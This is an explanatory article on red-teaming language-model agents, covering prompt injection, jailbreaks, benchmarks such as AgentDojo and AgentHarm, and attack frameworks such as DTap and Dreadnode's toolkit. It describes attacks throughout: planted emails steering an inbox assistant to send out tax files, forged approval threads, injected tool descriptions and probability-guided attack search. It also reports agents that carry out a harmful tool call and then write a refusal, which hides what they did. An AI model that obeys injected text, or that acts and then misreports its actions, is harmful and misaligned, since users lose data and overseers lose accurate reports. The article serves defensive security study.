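# Red-teaming AI agents before deployment: how unified attack frameworks are designed and why defenders use them

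## Language model agents, prompt injection and the practice of red-teaming

Red-teaming an AI agent means attacking it with its owner's consent to find out how it fails before a hostile attacker does. The agents discussed here are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as an email account, a web browser or a code terminal. Many act on a person's behalf while reading text that strangers wrote, and much of the danger comes from that combination. Testers can attack an agent with one-off tricks or build a unified attack framework, a single reusable system for producing attacks and recording the results. Either way, they need to know what the agent does during a task and where strangers' text gets in.

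### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's unread messages. The assistant's model only takes in and produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, combines the user's request with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool and any memory from earlier sessions, then passes all this to the model as one long text. The model writes a tool call, in this case a request to list the unread messages. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the end of the text and passes it all back to the model. This repeats until the model writes an answer for the user instead of another call.

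*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested its agents with only this simple loop. Some harnesses also prompt the model to write in a fixed pattern (a thought, an action, then a space for the returned observation) so that ordinary software can pick out the tool call. The record of messages, tool calls and tool results from one task is called the trajectory. A tester reads it afterwards to find the step where things went wrong.

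Suppose one of the unread emails comes from a stranger and contains instructions for any assistant reading the mailbox to find the user's tax documents and forward them to an outside address. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a nearly identical hypothetical. If the attack fails, the model summarises the email like any other and perhaps mentions the odd request. If it succeeds, the model's next tool call searches for tax files and the one after that emails them to the outside address. The assistant may then finish the summary as usual, leaving the user with no sign that anything went wrong.

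### Why a model may obey text that it should treat as data

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the form's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that language models have nowhere to put an equivalent barrier. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from data. His example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application.

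Developers wrap each part of the text in tags that give its role, such as system, user or tool output. They train models to give system prompts priority over user messages and to treat tool outputs as information rather than instructions. In the inbox example, the stranger's email arrives inside tool-output tags, so a model that relied on the tags would never follow instructions in it.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether role tags determine which role a model internally assigns to text. When an agent obeys instructions in an email, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether the model represented them internally as the user's words or correctly as part of an email. They therefore trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical web text wrapped in each of five role tags, so that the probes could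 learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on the "reasoning" measure with correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, so the assigned role depended on the style of the passages rather than their tags. In one model, text written in a user's style but placed inside tool-output tags scored 87.6% as user text and 9.3% as tool output.

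This confusion may cause the failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least confusion to 70% where they found the most. That correlation is strong, but it does not establish cause. An experiment by Ye and colleagues comes closer to showing a cause. They took text that imitated a model's own reasoning and removed the characteristic style while keeping the argument, and its success rate fell from 61% to 10%. However, the experiment tested imitated reasoning, not the more common case of an email that imitates the user.

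A language model agent may obey a command hidden in the content it reads, but it does not always do so. When Ye and colleagues tested a plain command hidden in a web page, most models followed it 0 to 2% of the time, though one small model followed it 26% of the time. Their explanation is that models have learned to recognise familiar attacks rather than to track who gave an instruction, so they fail when an attack looks unfamiliar. If this is right, a good score against known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

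### From a bad answer to a bad action

If a stranger's email tricked a chatbot without tools, the chatbot would produce a misleading summary, which could do harm only if a person read it and acted on it. An agent can act by itself, with permissions that the user granted for honest purposes. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because he doubts that anyone can remove the confusion.

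OpenAI published a demonstration in which a user asked the agent in its Atlas browser to draft an out-of-office reply. A planted email in the inbox contained instructions to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter, and the agent sent it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a less dramatic attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. An email written as a routine follow-up about restructuring contained instructions for the recipient's assistant to submit an employee's name and address to an outside site. The attack worked in half of the tests in which the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

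According to OpenAI, such attacks need a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the source is the stranger's email and the sink is the tool that sends mail. Removing either would keep the tax documents from being sent, but an email assistant needs both to read strangers' mail and to send mail to be useful.

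### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The email to the inbox assistant is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads to make it act for the attacker. The attacker never uses the assistant, and the user is usually the victim. In a direct prompt injection, the user writes a message to make the model break instructions that rank above the user's own. OpenAI, for example, ranks instructions by level of authority in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, and tells the models how to resolve conflicts between instructions. A jailbreak is a request written to get a model to give help that its developer's policy forbids.

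Real cases do not always sort themselves so neatly:

- A user copies a paragraph from a web page and pastes it into a chat, without noticing an instruction that the page's owner planted there. The instruction arrives in the user's message, which looks direct. But the user did not write it and stands to lose by it, so this is indirect injection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), also draws the line at who mounts the attack: the primary user or a third party.
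- A user writes a message dressed up as the developer's system prompt, announcing that the rules on drug synthesis no longer apply. Its aim makes it a jailbreak and its method makes it a direct injection. It is both.
- A customer talks a shop's assistant into reciting its confidential system prompt. The customer has overridden the developer's instruction but obtained no forbidden help, so this is direct injection and not a jailbreak.

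Sources define prompt injection differently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for attacks by a third party, which excludes direct injection. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) that people kept confusing the two terms. In his usage, an injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, while a jailbreak targets the model's safety training. He had also objected to an earlier NIST taxonomy that classed jailbreaks as prompt injection. The 2025 edition lists jailbreaks and direct injections as separate types of direct prompting attack.

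### What red-teaming can show

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red-teaming to Cold War simulations that the US military ran in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats. In computer security, the term came to mean an exercise in which a team attacks its own organisation, or a client's, with permission. For AI, *STAR* (2024) adopts the definition of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which calls red-teaming "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. Red-teaming differs from ordinary use because the tester is trying to make the system misbehave.

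A red team that gets the inbox assistant to forward the tax documents has proved that the failure exists and has a trajectory showing how it happened, but a failed attempt proves much less. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate the vulnerabilities open to attackers with more time, resources or luck. It also warns that a result describes only the time of testing, and that a new attack or an updated model can make it outdated.

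Unlike free-form red-teaming, a benchmark lets testers compare two assistants' failure rates directly, because both assistants receive the same attacks, such as a set of a few hundred emails. These rates don't measure how either assistant would fare against an attacker who had studied it and written a new email. The two methods overlap, because red teams build on benchmarks and some benchmarks accept new attacks.

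Penetration testers look for exploitable flaws in software and networks, such as a server that skips a password check. Such a flaw can usually be exploited every time until someone patches it. The inbox attack can succeed even when every server is secure, every password is correct and the agent uses only permissions it legitimately holds. A penetration test confined to the software could therefore miss it, while a red team that sends only emails will not find network problems such as an open port.

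Tests of dangerous capabilities measure the most a model can do, for example whether it can break into a hardened computer network. A low score is reassuring about that particular harm even if the model's safeguards are poor, but a high score doesn't show whether an attacker could get past the safeguards to use the capability. Neither score would tell defenders much about the inbox case, where the harmful act is sending an email, which any useful assistant can do.

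### From offensive questions to hijacked agents, 2022 to 2024

Early red-teaming of language models relied on people to write the test cases, which was slow and expensive. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to generate questions for the chatbot under test and a classifier to flag offensive answers. Half a million generated questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. Training the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of its questions then contained the word "invisible", because the training had settled on one successful line of questioning. Perez and colleagues also cautioned that if no question draws a harmful reply, that is evidence of low risk only for questions like the ones asked. Human attackers were still useful, and later that year Anthropic released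 38,961 red-team attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022).

In all this work the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which someone else plants instructions in material the model reads. They showed that text on a web page, invisible to a human visitor, could steer the Bing chatbot when a user had the page open in the browser. Attackers could also plant prompts in emails, code repositories and shared documents. The possible harms they described were those of ordinary computer security, such as data theft, fraud, intrusion and even worms, in which an assistant that reads and sends email passes the malicious prompt on to new victims. Their evidence consisted of worked demonstrations, which established that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed.

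A few months later Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, turned jailbreaking into an optimisation problem. Until then, people had devised most jailbreaks themselves. The new program searched for a string of tokens to append to a forbidden request, using the internal gradients of freely downloadable models to pick changes that made the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The strings also worked on commercial models whose internals the researchers could not see, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. After that, keeping a model's weights secret no longer looked like much protection against such attacks.

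The three benchmarks of 2024 applied these ideas to agents. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Thirty of the instructions cause direct harm, such as a money transfer or an unlocked front door, and 32 steal private data. Each case starts after a tool has returned the poisoned content and tests what the agent does next. A GPT-4 agent whose prompt explained how to use tools followed the attacker's instruction 24% of the time, and 47% of the time when a stock phrase reinforced it. A version of GPT-4 fine-tuned for tool use did so about 7% of the time, with or without the phrase. In the theft cases, the prompted GPT-4 agent fetched the private data about a third of the time, and it nearly always sent on the data it fetched.

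Starting the test so late spares the agent the job of planning and finishing the user's task. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, instead built four small working worlds, for office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking, with 74 tools that read and change their contents. Every user task in a world meets every attacker goal in it:

| World | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
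|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

When the agent has finished, ordinary code checks the state of its environment, such as whether money has been transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model for this check because an injection that hijacked the agent might also hijack the checker. They also measured whether the agent still did the user's job, since an agent could resist every attack by doing nothing. The models available at the time solved fewer than 66% of the tasks with no attacker present, and attacks on the best performers succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task too.

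In AgentHarm, the user is the attacker. The benchmark contains 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, from fraud to terrorism. Each task has four versions, which vary in detail and in whether they include a hint, for a total of 440. In one task, the user asks the agent to find a passport forger and place an order. The tools are harmless imitations, and the tasks are easy enough that Andriushchenko and colleagues do not consider the ability to complete them dangerous in itself. The score depends on whether the agent completes the task as well as whether it refuses, because a jailbreak that leaves the agent unable to carry out the task is less worrying. Leading models complied with many of the requests without any jailbreak, and did so far more often with a simple, lightly adapted chatbot jailbreak template.

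AgentDojo has remained in use partly because other researchers can add to it. By June 2026 it offered over 900 combinations of user task and attacker goal, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *StepGuard* (2026) used both AgentDojo and AgentDyn to test models that screen an agent's tool calls. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and some of its third-party instructions are helpful, so an agent cannot do well by ignoring them all. The scores have become less informative, however. In July 2026 OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

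## What a unified attack framework is and the argument for using one

Suppose the company behind the inbox assistant wants to know, before release, whether a stranger's email can make the assistant forward the user's tax documents. An engineer could spend an afternoon sending it hostile emails and might well get the documents. A unified attack framework runs the same kind of test using seven parts that stay fixed from one attack to the next, so that other people can repeat the test, extend it or run it on a different agent.

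### The seven parts

| Part | What it settles | In the inbox test |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | What the simulated attacker wants, knows, can change and can try | A stranger wants the tax documents, can send one email per attempt and cannot see the system prompt |
| Source of scenarios | Which user tasks, attacker goals and entry points to combine | Everyday requests paired with thefts and false payments, arriving by email, attachment or calendar invitation |
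| Attacker | Who or what writes the attacks | A language model that writes the emails |
| Interface | How an attack reaches the target | Software that puts the email in a simulated mailbox, starts the assistant and restores the mailbox afterwards |
| Judge | What counts as success | Code that checks whether a tax file reached the outside address |
| Search loop | What happens after a failure | The attacker rewrites the email, up to ten times |
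| Log | What the testers keep | Every email, trajectory and verdict, with the versions of the model and harness |

In a run, the attacker model writes an email for one scenario and the interface delivers it. The interface then gives the assistant being tested the user's ordinary request to summarise the morning's mail. The judge checks whether anything has arrived at the outside address. If nothing has, the attacker model reads the trajectory, works out whether the assistant overlooked the email or read it and refused to follow it, and tries again. The log records every step.

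The engineer could skip any of these parts and still break the assistant, but each omission makes the result harder to use. Without a written threat model, the engineer may loosen the system prompt to make progress, and a successful attack then reveals little about what a stranger could do. Without a source of scenarios, the engineer tests the tax documents because everyone has been talking about them, and nobody tries a calendar invitation. If the attacker is whoever happened to be free, a second engineer with different tricks will get a different answer. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) make this complaint about language model testing in general in *garak*, arguing that ad hoc methods are inefficient, hard to replicate and entirely dependent on the skill of the people involved.

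Pasting an email into the chat window is much faster than building a simulated mailbox, but it tests a different attack because the model receives the text as a user message instead of a tool result. Research code often has a similar limitation. According to *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026), researchers usually package attack algorithms as monolithic scripts, while agent harnesses rarely offer a way to roll back a conversation or simulate a tool.

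Without a proper judge, an engineer has to rely on the assistant's reply, which can be misleading. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents often carried out a harmful tool call and then refused, so a tester who read only the refusal would have recorded a pass. Without a search loop, the engineer may send one email, see it fail and call the assistant safe. Without a log, nobody can resend the successful email after the developers change the system prompt to check whether the change helped.

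### DTap, a platform with nearly every part

The platform Chen and colleagues released in May 2026 comes close to having all seven. It simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, across 14 domains such as finance and medicine. Agents reach the services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for applications to offer tools to language models. The simulated tools copy the names, descriptions and return formats of real tools, and testers can reset each service to any saved state.

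DTap has two threat models. In the indirect one, a third party tampers with an email, a tool's description or a skill (an installable package of instructions and scripts that extends an agent). In the direct one, the user is the attacker. To produce scenarios, the team collected more than 60 policies and regulations, drew over 300 risk categories from them and wrote over 4,000 malicious goals.

The attacker, DTap-Red, is itself a language model agent, with more than 200 attack strategies and a memory of what has worked before. In one attack, similar to the inbox case, it plants a forged email thread in which the user seems to have approved a request for data. The target infers consent and sends confidential records to the attacker. A program written for that attack goal then checks the simulated services to see whether the data arrived. If the attack fails, a separate judge reads the trajectory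 and explains why. For instance, if the target never saw the email, DTap-Red may move its instruction into a tool description.

When Chen and colleagues gave agents the malicious goals in plain words, almost all refused nearly every time. DTap-Red's attacks succeeded much more often. In the indirect tests, success rates ranged from 17.7% against the personal assistant OpenClaw running GPT-5.5 to 55.7% against a Gemini 3 Pro agent built with Google's development kit. In the direct tests, they ranged from 26.9% against Anthropic's Claude Code to 59.6% against OpenClaw running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The harness also affected success rates. With GPT-5.2 as the model, indirect attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's agent kit and 35.6% in OpenClaw, although the two completed almost the same share of ordinary tasks.

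These figures measure how well attacks developed against one agent work on others. DTap-Red's search loop had up to ten rounds to break an agent running GPT-5.1. Chen and colleagues then selected good attacks by hand and replayed them unchanged on the other agents. An attacker who adapted to each agent could do better. Six of the researchers, including the project's leader, have posts at Virtue AI, an AI security company that helped fund the work.

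### Four meanings of "unified"

Developers use "unified" for several kinds of breadth, and a tool can have one without the others. *UDora* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2025) is unified in that it uses a single method for malicious users and malicious content. It optimises a string of text that an attacker can put either in the user's instruction or in something the agent reads. Such a string made a real email agent send a user's recent private emails to an attacker. The method requires access to the model's internals, or at least its token probabilities.

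*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a unified attack framework as one procedure for testing any agent for many kinds of risk. The procedure starts from the agent's list of tools and writes test cases to fit them. For an email agent, one test might have the user ask it to leak a social security number, and another might put that request in an incoming message. The procedure works with black-box access, meaning that the tester sees what the agent does but not the model's weights or internal computations.

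Dreadnode and Tencent have since used the word more broadly. Dreadnode applies it to a toolkit that attacks old and new kinds of AI, and Tencent applies it to a scanner that covers an agent from its servers to its model.

### Dreadnode's agent and the Llama Scout test

In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe a toolkit from their security company, Dreadnode, that targets both language models and older machine-learning systems such as image classifiers. An attack on a classifier changes a picture slightly until the classifier mislabels it, and a jailbreak changes the wording of a request until the model complies. Dheekonda and colleagues treat both as the same loop of proposing a candidate, testing it on the target, scoring the result and refining the candidate. An image attack is scored on how much it changed the picture and how the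 classifier responded, while a jailbreak is scored on how fully the model's reply achieves the forbidden goal.

The toolkit contains over 45 attack strategies, over 450 transforms (functions that rewrite a prompt, for example by translating or encoding it) and over 130 scorers, which judge the replies. The operator doesn't need to know any of them. The operator types a goal in ordinary English, and an AI agent chooses the attacks, writes and runs a Python script, scores the replies and sorts the findings by severity. The operator can then ask for a different approach without repeating the set-up.

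To demonstrate it, Dheekonda and colleagues attacked Meta's Llama Scout with 68 goals involving harmful content or bias. The agent used three known strategies. Crescendo moves from innocent questions to the forbidden one over several turns. The other two search through many rewrites of a prompt and prune the weak ones. The agent combined the strategies with four transforms or with none. The language model Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. In about three hours, the agent ran 674 attacks made up of 7,727 trials, and the operator wrote no code.

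The reported success rate of 85% looks too high. It matches 573 findings from 674 attacks, but only 401 attacks (59.5%) were full jailbreaks, while 20 were partial and 253 were refusals. Of the findings, 421 were of medium severity or above, which is exactly the total of full and partial jailbreaks. The other 152 were of low severity and were apparently counted as refusals in the outcome figures. If so, about 62% of attacks at least partly succeeded. The rates for the three strategies are between 96% and 100%, so they cannot average to 85%. They are perhaps measured per goal rather than per attack.

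The test also did not try out the unification itself. Only four of the strategies target older machine-learning systems, and the agent used none of them. Llama Scout had no mailbox or any other tool, so the test is weak evidence about attacks on agents. No one timed human experts on the same job, so the claim that the toolkit shortens red-teaming "from weeks to hours" rests on the developers' experience. They acknowledge that they have not compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's, and they add that a comprehensive assessment takes days.

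Dreadnode has a commercial interest in these results. The underlying code is open source, but operators need access to the company's platform to use the agent, and Dreadnode's *Run your first AI red-teaming campaign* explains that the platform records every campaign. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* repeated the figure of 674 attacks in three hours without the caveats, presenting it as a sign of a wider move to automated testing.

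### AI-Infra-Guard's four layers

*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the kind of evidence a tester needs. Testers can tell from a version number that a server runs a program with a known flaw, but not whether an assistant will obey a hostile email. Nor can they tell from one conversation how often jailbreaks succeed against a model. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard therefore divides an agent into four layers and tests each with the method that needs the fewest resources to produce the right evidence.

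| Layer | A question about the inbox assistant | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Can outsiders reach its model server without a password? | 1,443 vulnerability rules covering 75 software components |
| Tools | Does the mail tool's code or description contain anything hostile? | A language model reads the code, or calls the live tool and studies its responses |
| Agent behaviour | Can someone talk it into leaking data or misusing a tool? | An attacking agent converses with it, escalating after each refusal |
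| Model | How often does the model give in to jailbreaks? | At least 26 ways of altering a request, applied to about 7,200 harmful prompts |

Some of the engineering would be useful in any framework. The language model that audits tools tends to report too much, so it is given long instructions on what to ignore. It must also treat the audited files as untrusted, because an attacker could plant a line in the code telling the auditor to report nothing. At the behaviour layer, one test asks the agent to fetch a web page containing a known token and counts a success only if the token appears in the reply, which is much stronger evidence than another model's opinion of the reply.

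The test for indirect injection is less convincing because it puts an invented document and its hidden instruction in one chat message, the same shortcut the engineer took by pasting an email into the chat window. It could reveal that an assistant obeys any instruction it sees, but it would not test the route by which a stranger's email would reach the assistant.

Yang and colleagues report detection results only for the tool's skill scanner. On their own benchmark, the scanner flagged 99.7% of the bad skills and 6.6% of the harmless ones when running Claude Opus 4.6, and 99.0% and 18.7% when running GPT-5.5. They give no comparable figures for the other layers, so it is unclear how much those layers catch, despite their long lists of rules and attacks. So far the layers share a server and a report format but otherwise work separately. Yang and colleagues plan to use discoveries in one layer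 to guide the tests in another.

AI-Infra-Guard is free, although its skill scanner consults Tencent Cloud's threat-intelligence service. Its makers produced the comparison in which it alone covers all four layers. Cankurt, in *AI-Infra-Guard*, a review updated in November 2026, warns that the default installation has no authentication, a kind of exposure the tool itself looks for, and must not face a public network.

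### Cases at the edge of the definition

A bare list of hostile prompts lacks the judge, search loop and stated threat model of a framework. garak, an open-source scanner, has many probes that send stored prompts in a set order, sometimes thousands in a run. It also has connectors for almost any system that produces text, detectors that judge the replies, and a log of every prompt and success. One probe adapts to the target, using a small model trained on conversations that went wrong to answer whatever the target has just written. This probe drew toxic replies from GPT-2 17% of the time and from GPT-4 2.9%.

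Users of garak have to supply the threat model. Derczynski and colleagues count a reply as a security failure only if it breaks a policy that someone has set for the model. They also exclude problems in the wider system, such as weak access controls. Garak is nearly a complete framework for a chatbot but only part of one for the inbox assistant, because it has no mailbox to put an email in. Red Hat builds garak into a commercial package for testing models before deployment and guarding them afterwards.

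Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit of components that teams can use to script their own attacks. *PyRIT* (2024) reports that the company's red team had used it in more than 100 operations. Two teams could build such different tests with it that their results would not be comparable, so it becomes a framework only when a team chooses the scenarios, attacker and judge and keeps them the same across tests. Dheekonda, one of PyRIT's developers, now argues that with such toolkits, operators spend more time assembling code than attacking.

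Public contests fix nearly every part of a test except the attacker. In a challenge that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, participants broke every model many times. Breaks per chat ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. Nobody can recruit the same crowd to test next year's model, so a contest does not meet the definition of a unified framework. But a framework can reuse attacks from a contest. NIST reports that some families of attack from an agent red-teaming competition worked across scenarios and models. Those that beat robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true.

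*HarmBench* (2024) meets the definition for chatbots and shows how recent the idea is. Its developers wanted the breadth, comparability and robust metrics they found missing from earlier evaluations, and they ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) credits it with a clearly specified threat model and reproducible scoring. But HarmBench mainly measured whether models refused harmful requests, which does not show whether an assistant will email a tax return to a stranger.

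### Why defenders might need one

The argument for using a unified framework rests on four premises, each of which evidence could overturn.

1. Attackers adapt. Someone whose email fails will write a different one. This would be wrong if, against well-defended agents, people who revised their attacks did no better than people who sent the same number of stock attacks.
2. Results can guide decisions only if the testers state their conditions and others can repeat them. A success rate of 5% is hard to interpret if nobody knows how many attempts the attacker had or what the attacker could see. Informal tests that predicted failures after release as well as controlled tests did would count against this.
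3. One technique that nobody examined is enough to break a system. This would fail if techniques stood or fell together, so that a small sample predicted the rest. It would also fail if a system-level defence, meaning a protection outside the model such as a block on sending mail after reading a stranger's message, made every successful injection harmless.
4. Findings must be reusable, because developers need old attacks to check their fixes and to train new models. There would be little point in keeping them if attacks stopped working at each update, never carried over to other agents and taught a model nothing beyond the attacks themselves.

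If all four hold, defenders need a varied and adaptive attacker working under recorded conditions. A disciplined team could provide that without a unified framework by writing down its threat model, varying its techniques and keeping good notes. This may be enough for an agent with two tools and one plausible attacker, so the rest of the argument for a framework depends on scale. An assistant with 20 kinds of user task, 20 attacker goals and five entry points has 2,000 scenarios, and at ten attempts each the team would have to write 20,000 attacks.

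### Objections to publishing and standardising

Anyone can download garak, and Derczynski and colleagues concede that its release may help malicious users at first. They expect the net effect to be good, because publishing exploits has spurred work on defences in computer security. That precedent is less reassuring for prompt injection. If David C is right that nobody can fully fix it, attackers can use a published attack immediately, while defenders can only reduce the risk.

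How much a unified framework helps attackers depends on which parts are public. Many of garak's probes package attacks that researchers had already described, so withholding them would achieve little. Releasing a program that invents new attacks on a chosen agent, or a collection of attacks that still work on products in use, is more worrying. Developers can publish the scenarios, interface and judge so that others can check results, and restrict access to the strongest attack program. Outsiders could then verify whether an attack worked, but not how much effort went into the attempt. That is a real loss, but it seems worth accepting for attacks on live products.

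A shared framework can also become a test that developers game. Derczynski and colleagues describe how fixed sets of prompts "rot". Developers fix the problems that the prompts expose, the prompts may leak into training data, and scores keep rising while the set represents less and less of what real attackers do. They conclude that nobody should treat garak's results as a benchmark. DTap's stored attacks face the same risk now that they are public. An attacker that writes new attacks for each target helps, but developers can also train a model against the patterns of one attacker. A better remedy is to keep the scenarios and judge stable, keep some scenarios private and replace the attacker regularly. Testers then have to rerun older agents against each new attacker to tell whether agents have become safer or the attacker has merely changed.

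Standard procedure may also make people less inventive. An operator who only types goals into Dreadnode's agent may never learn to devise an attack that its catalogue lacks. Dheekonda and colleagues reply that people still decide what to probe and which risks to accept. They also cite an analysis of 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Those challenges were set in advance, so the figures don't measure how well either approach comes up with new kinds of attack. Perez and colleagues found that automated attackers can also produce a narrow range of attacks.

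The large frameworks have taken a lot of human work. DTap took 17 red-teaming specialists about 16,000 hours over 20 months, and people wrote its malicious goals and the programs that judge them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) likewise describes how Microsoft's red team moved from fully manual probing to red-teaming supported by automation. The danger is greater for a company that buys a finished framework and dismisses its testers. It would be safer to have some people attack the agent without the framework's catalogue and add whatever they find to the catalogue.

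## What the simulated attacker may know, change and try

In the threat model for the inbox test, a stranger wants the tax documents, can send one email per attempt and cannot see the system prompt. Two teams could follow this model and still report very different success rates if one lets its attacker try 500 times and read the assistant's whole trajectory after each failure, while the other allows only five emails and gives no feedback. To make results comparable, testers have to specify the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, place of entry and number of attempts, and the rules for a valid attack.

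### From one sentence to a full threat model

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test much like the inbox case. Engineers invent a conversation in which the user has mentioned something private, such as a passport number. The user then asks the agent to summarise the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attacker's goal is to make the agent send the private detail to an outside address. A judge can check this without interpretation, whereas a vaguer goal, such as "misuse the mailbox", would require each tester to decide what counts.

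Google's attacker has never seen the conversation, so the email has to work whatever the user mentioned, which is harder than asking for a passport number by name. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr treat knowledge of the user's task as separate from access to the model. Their attacker may know the exact task and details such as file names, or only what kind of work the agent does. Either way, they assume the attacker knows how the agent is built, including its tools and prompt templates. This assumption goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

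The place of entry is where the attacker may insert text, which for the inbox assistant could be an email, an attachment or a calendar invitation. An attacker who can also change the mail tool's description is someone who publishes tools, rather than someone who only sends emails. A test can also allow more attempts than a real attack would, because a program can restore the simulated mailbox after every failure. A stranger who sends 500 hostile emails to a real mailbox will probably be noticed.

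### Weights, probabilities or text alone

A tester with white-box access has the model's weights and can calculate how a small change to the attack would change the model's output. Anyone can get this access if the weights are free to download, so developers of such models should treat a white-box attacker as realistic. A customer of a commercial model usually has only black-box access and must work from the model's replies.

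Some systems fall in between because they also reveal token probabilities. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it produces one, and some commercial interfaces return some of these probabilities. Suppose the assistant ignores two hostile emails and writes the same harmless summary both times. An attacker who sees only the text can't tell which email came closer to working. The probabilities may show that the call to search for tax files had a one-in-a-million chance after the first email and a one-in-a-thousand chance after the second, so an attacker who has them will work on the second. Two of the three attacks in Google's framework receive a score of this kind, and the third receives only text.

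Zhang and colleagues used the model's output probabilities in their UDora attack on a real email agent running on GPT-4o. They could not calculate gradients for GPT-4o, so they tried changes to the attack string and kept those that made the agent more likely to name the desired tool in its reasoning. A stranger attacking someone's inbox wouldn't receive these probabilities. The stranger would have to build a copy of the assistant on the same model, practise on it and hope that the real mailbox was similar enough.

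### Three published threat models

The attackers in UDora, GPT-Red and AutoPI differ on almost every point. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to write attacks. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes a program that works through a catalogue of injection techniques and rewrites the attempts that fail. The table covers only GPT-Red's indirect injections, although OpenAI also trained the model on direct injections and jailbreaks.

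| | UDora | GPT-Red | AutoPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the agent call a chosen tool or select a chosen product | Leak private data, run untrusted code or destroy files, among others | Whatever goal the benchmark pairs with the user's task |
| Knowledge | The agent's prompt and written reasoning | Usually the user's latest message and the original text at the point of attack | The user's task, but not the system prompt or any defences |
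| Access | The whole model, or token probabilities for real agents | Queries to the target, sometimes with full trajectories and often with token probabilities | A transcript and a success signal after each attempt |
| Place of entry | The user's instruction or text that a tool returns | One tool response or a few unprivileged files | The places that the benchmark sets aside for injections |
| Attempts | 500 or 1,000 optimisation steps per case | A limited number of queries, then one final attack | At most 133 to 601 per scenario, depending on the search strategy |
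| Validity rules | The string goes in a fixed place, such as a product's title | Programs and language models reject invalid attacks | Software discards lines that omit the goal or break the file format |

None of the three simulated attackers is the strongest in every respect. UDora's sees the most of the model. AutoPI's can't see the model's probabilities, but it can fail hundreds of times and read a transcript of each failure, including the agent's tool calls and their results. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant has none of this information and learns at most whether the documents arrived. Because the tests give their attackers different advantages, their success rates can't be compared directly.

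### Ruling out attacks that no outsider could make

Rewarding an attacker program for every success does not keep it within the limits of a real outsider. If it could edit the whole trajectory, it might rewrite the user's request to ask the assistant to send the tax files away. The assistant would comply, and the test would record a successful attack even though a stranger's email played no part in it. OpenAI warns that there are many ways to cheat like this. A real attacker might control part of a web page, for example, but not the way the agent's search tool works or formats its results.

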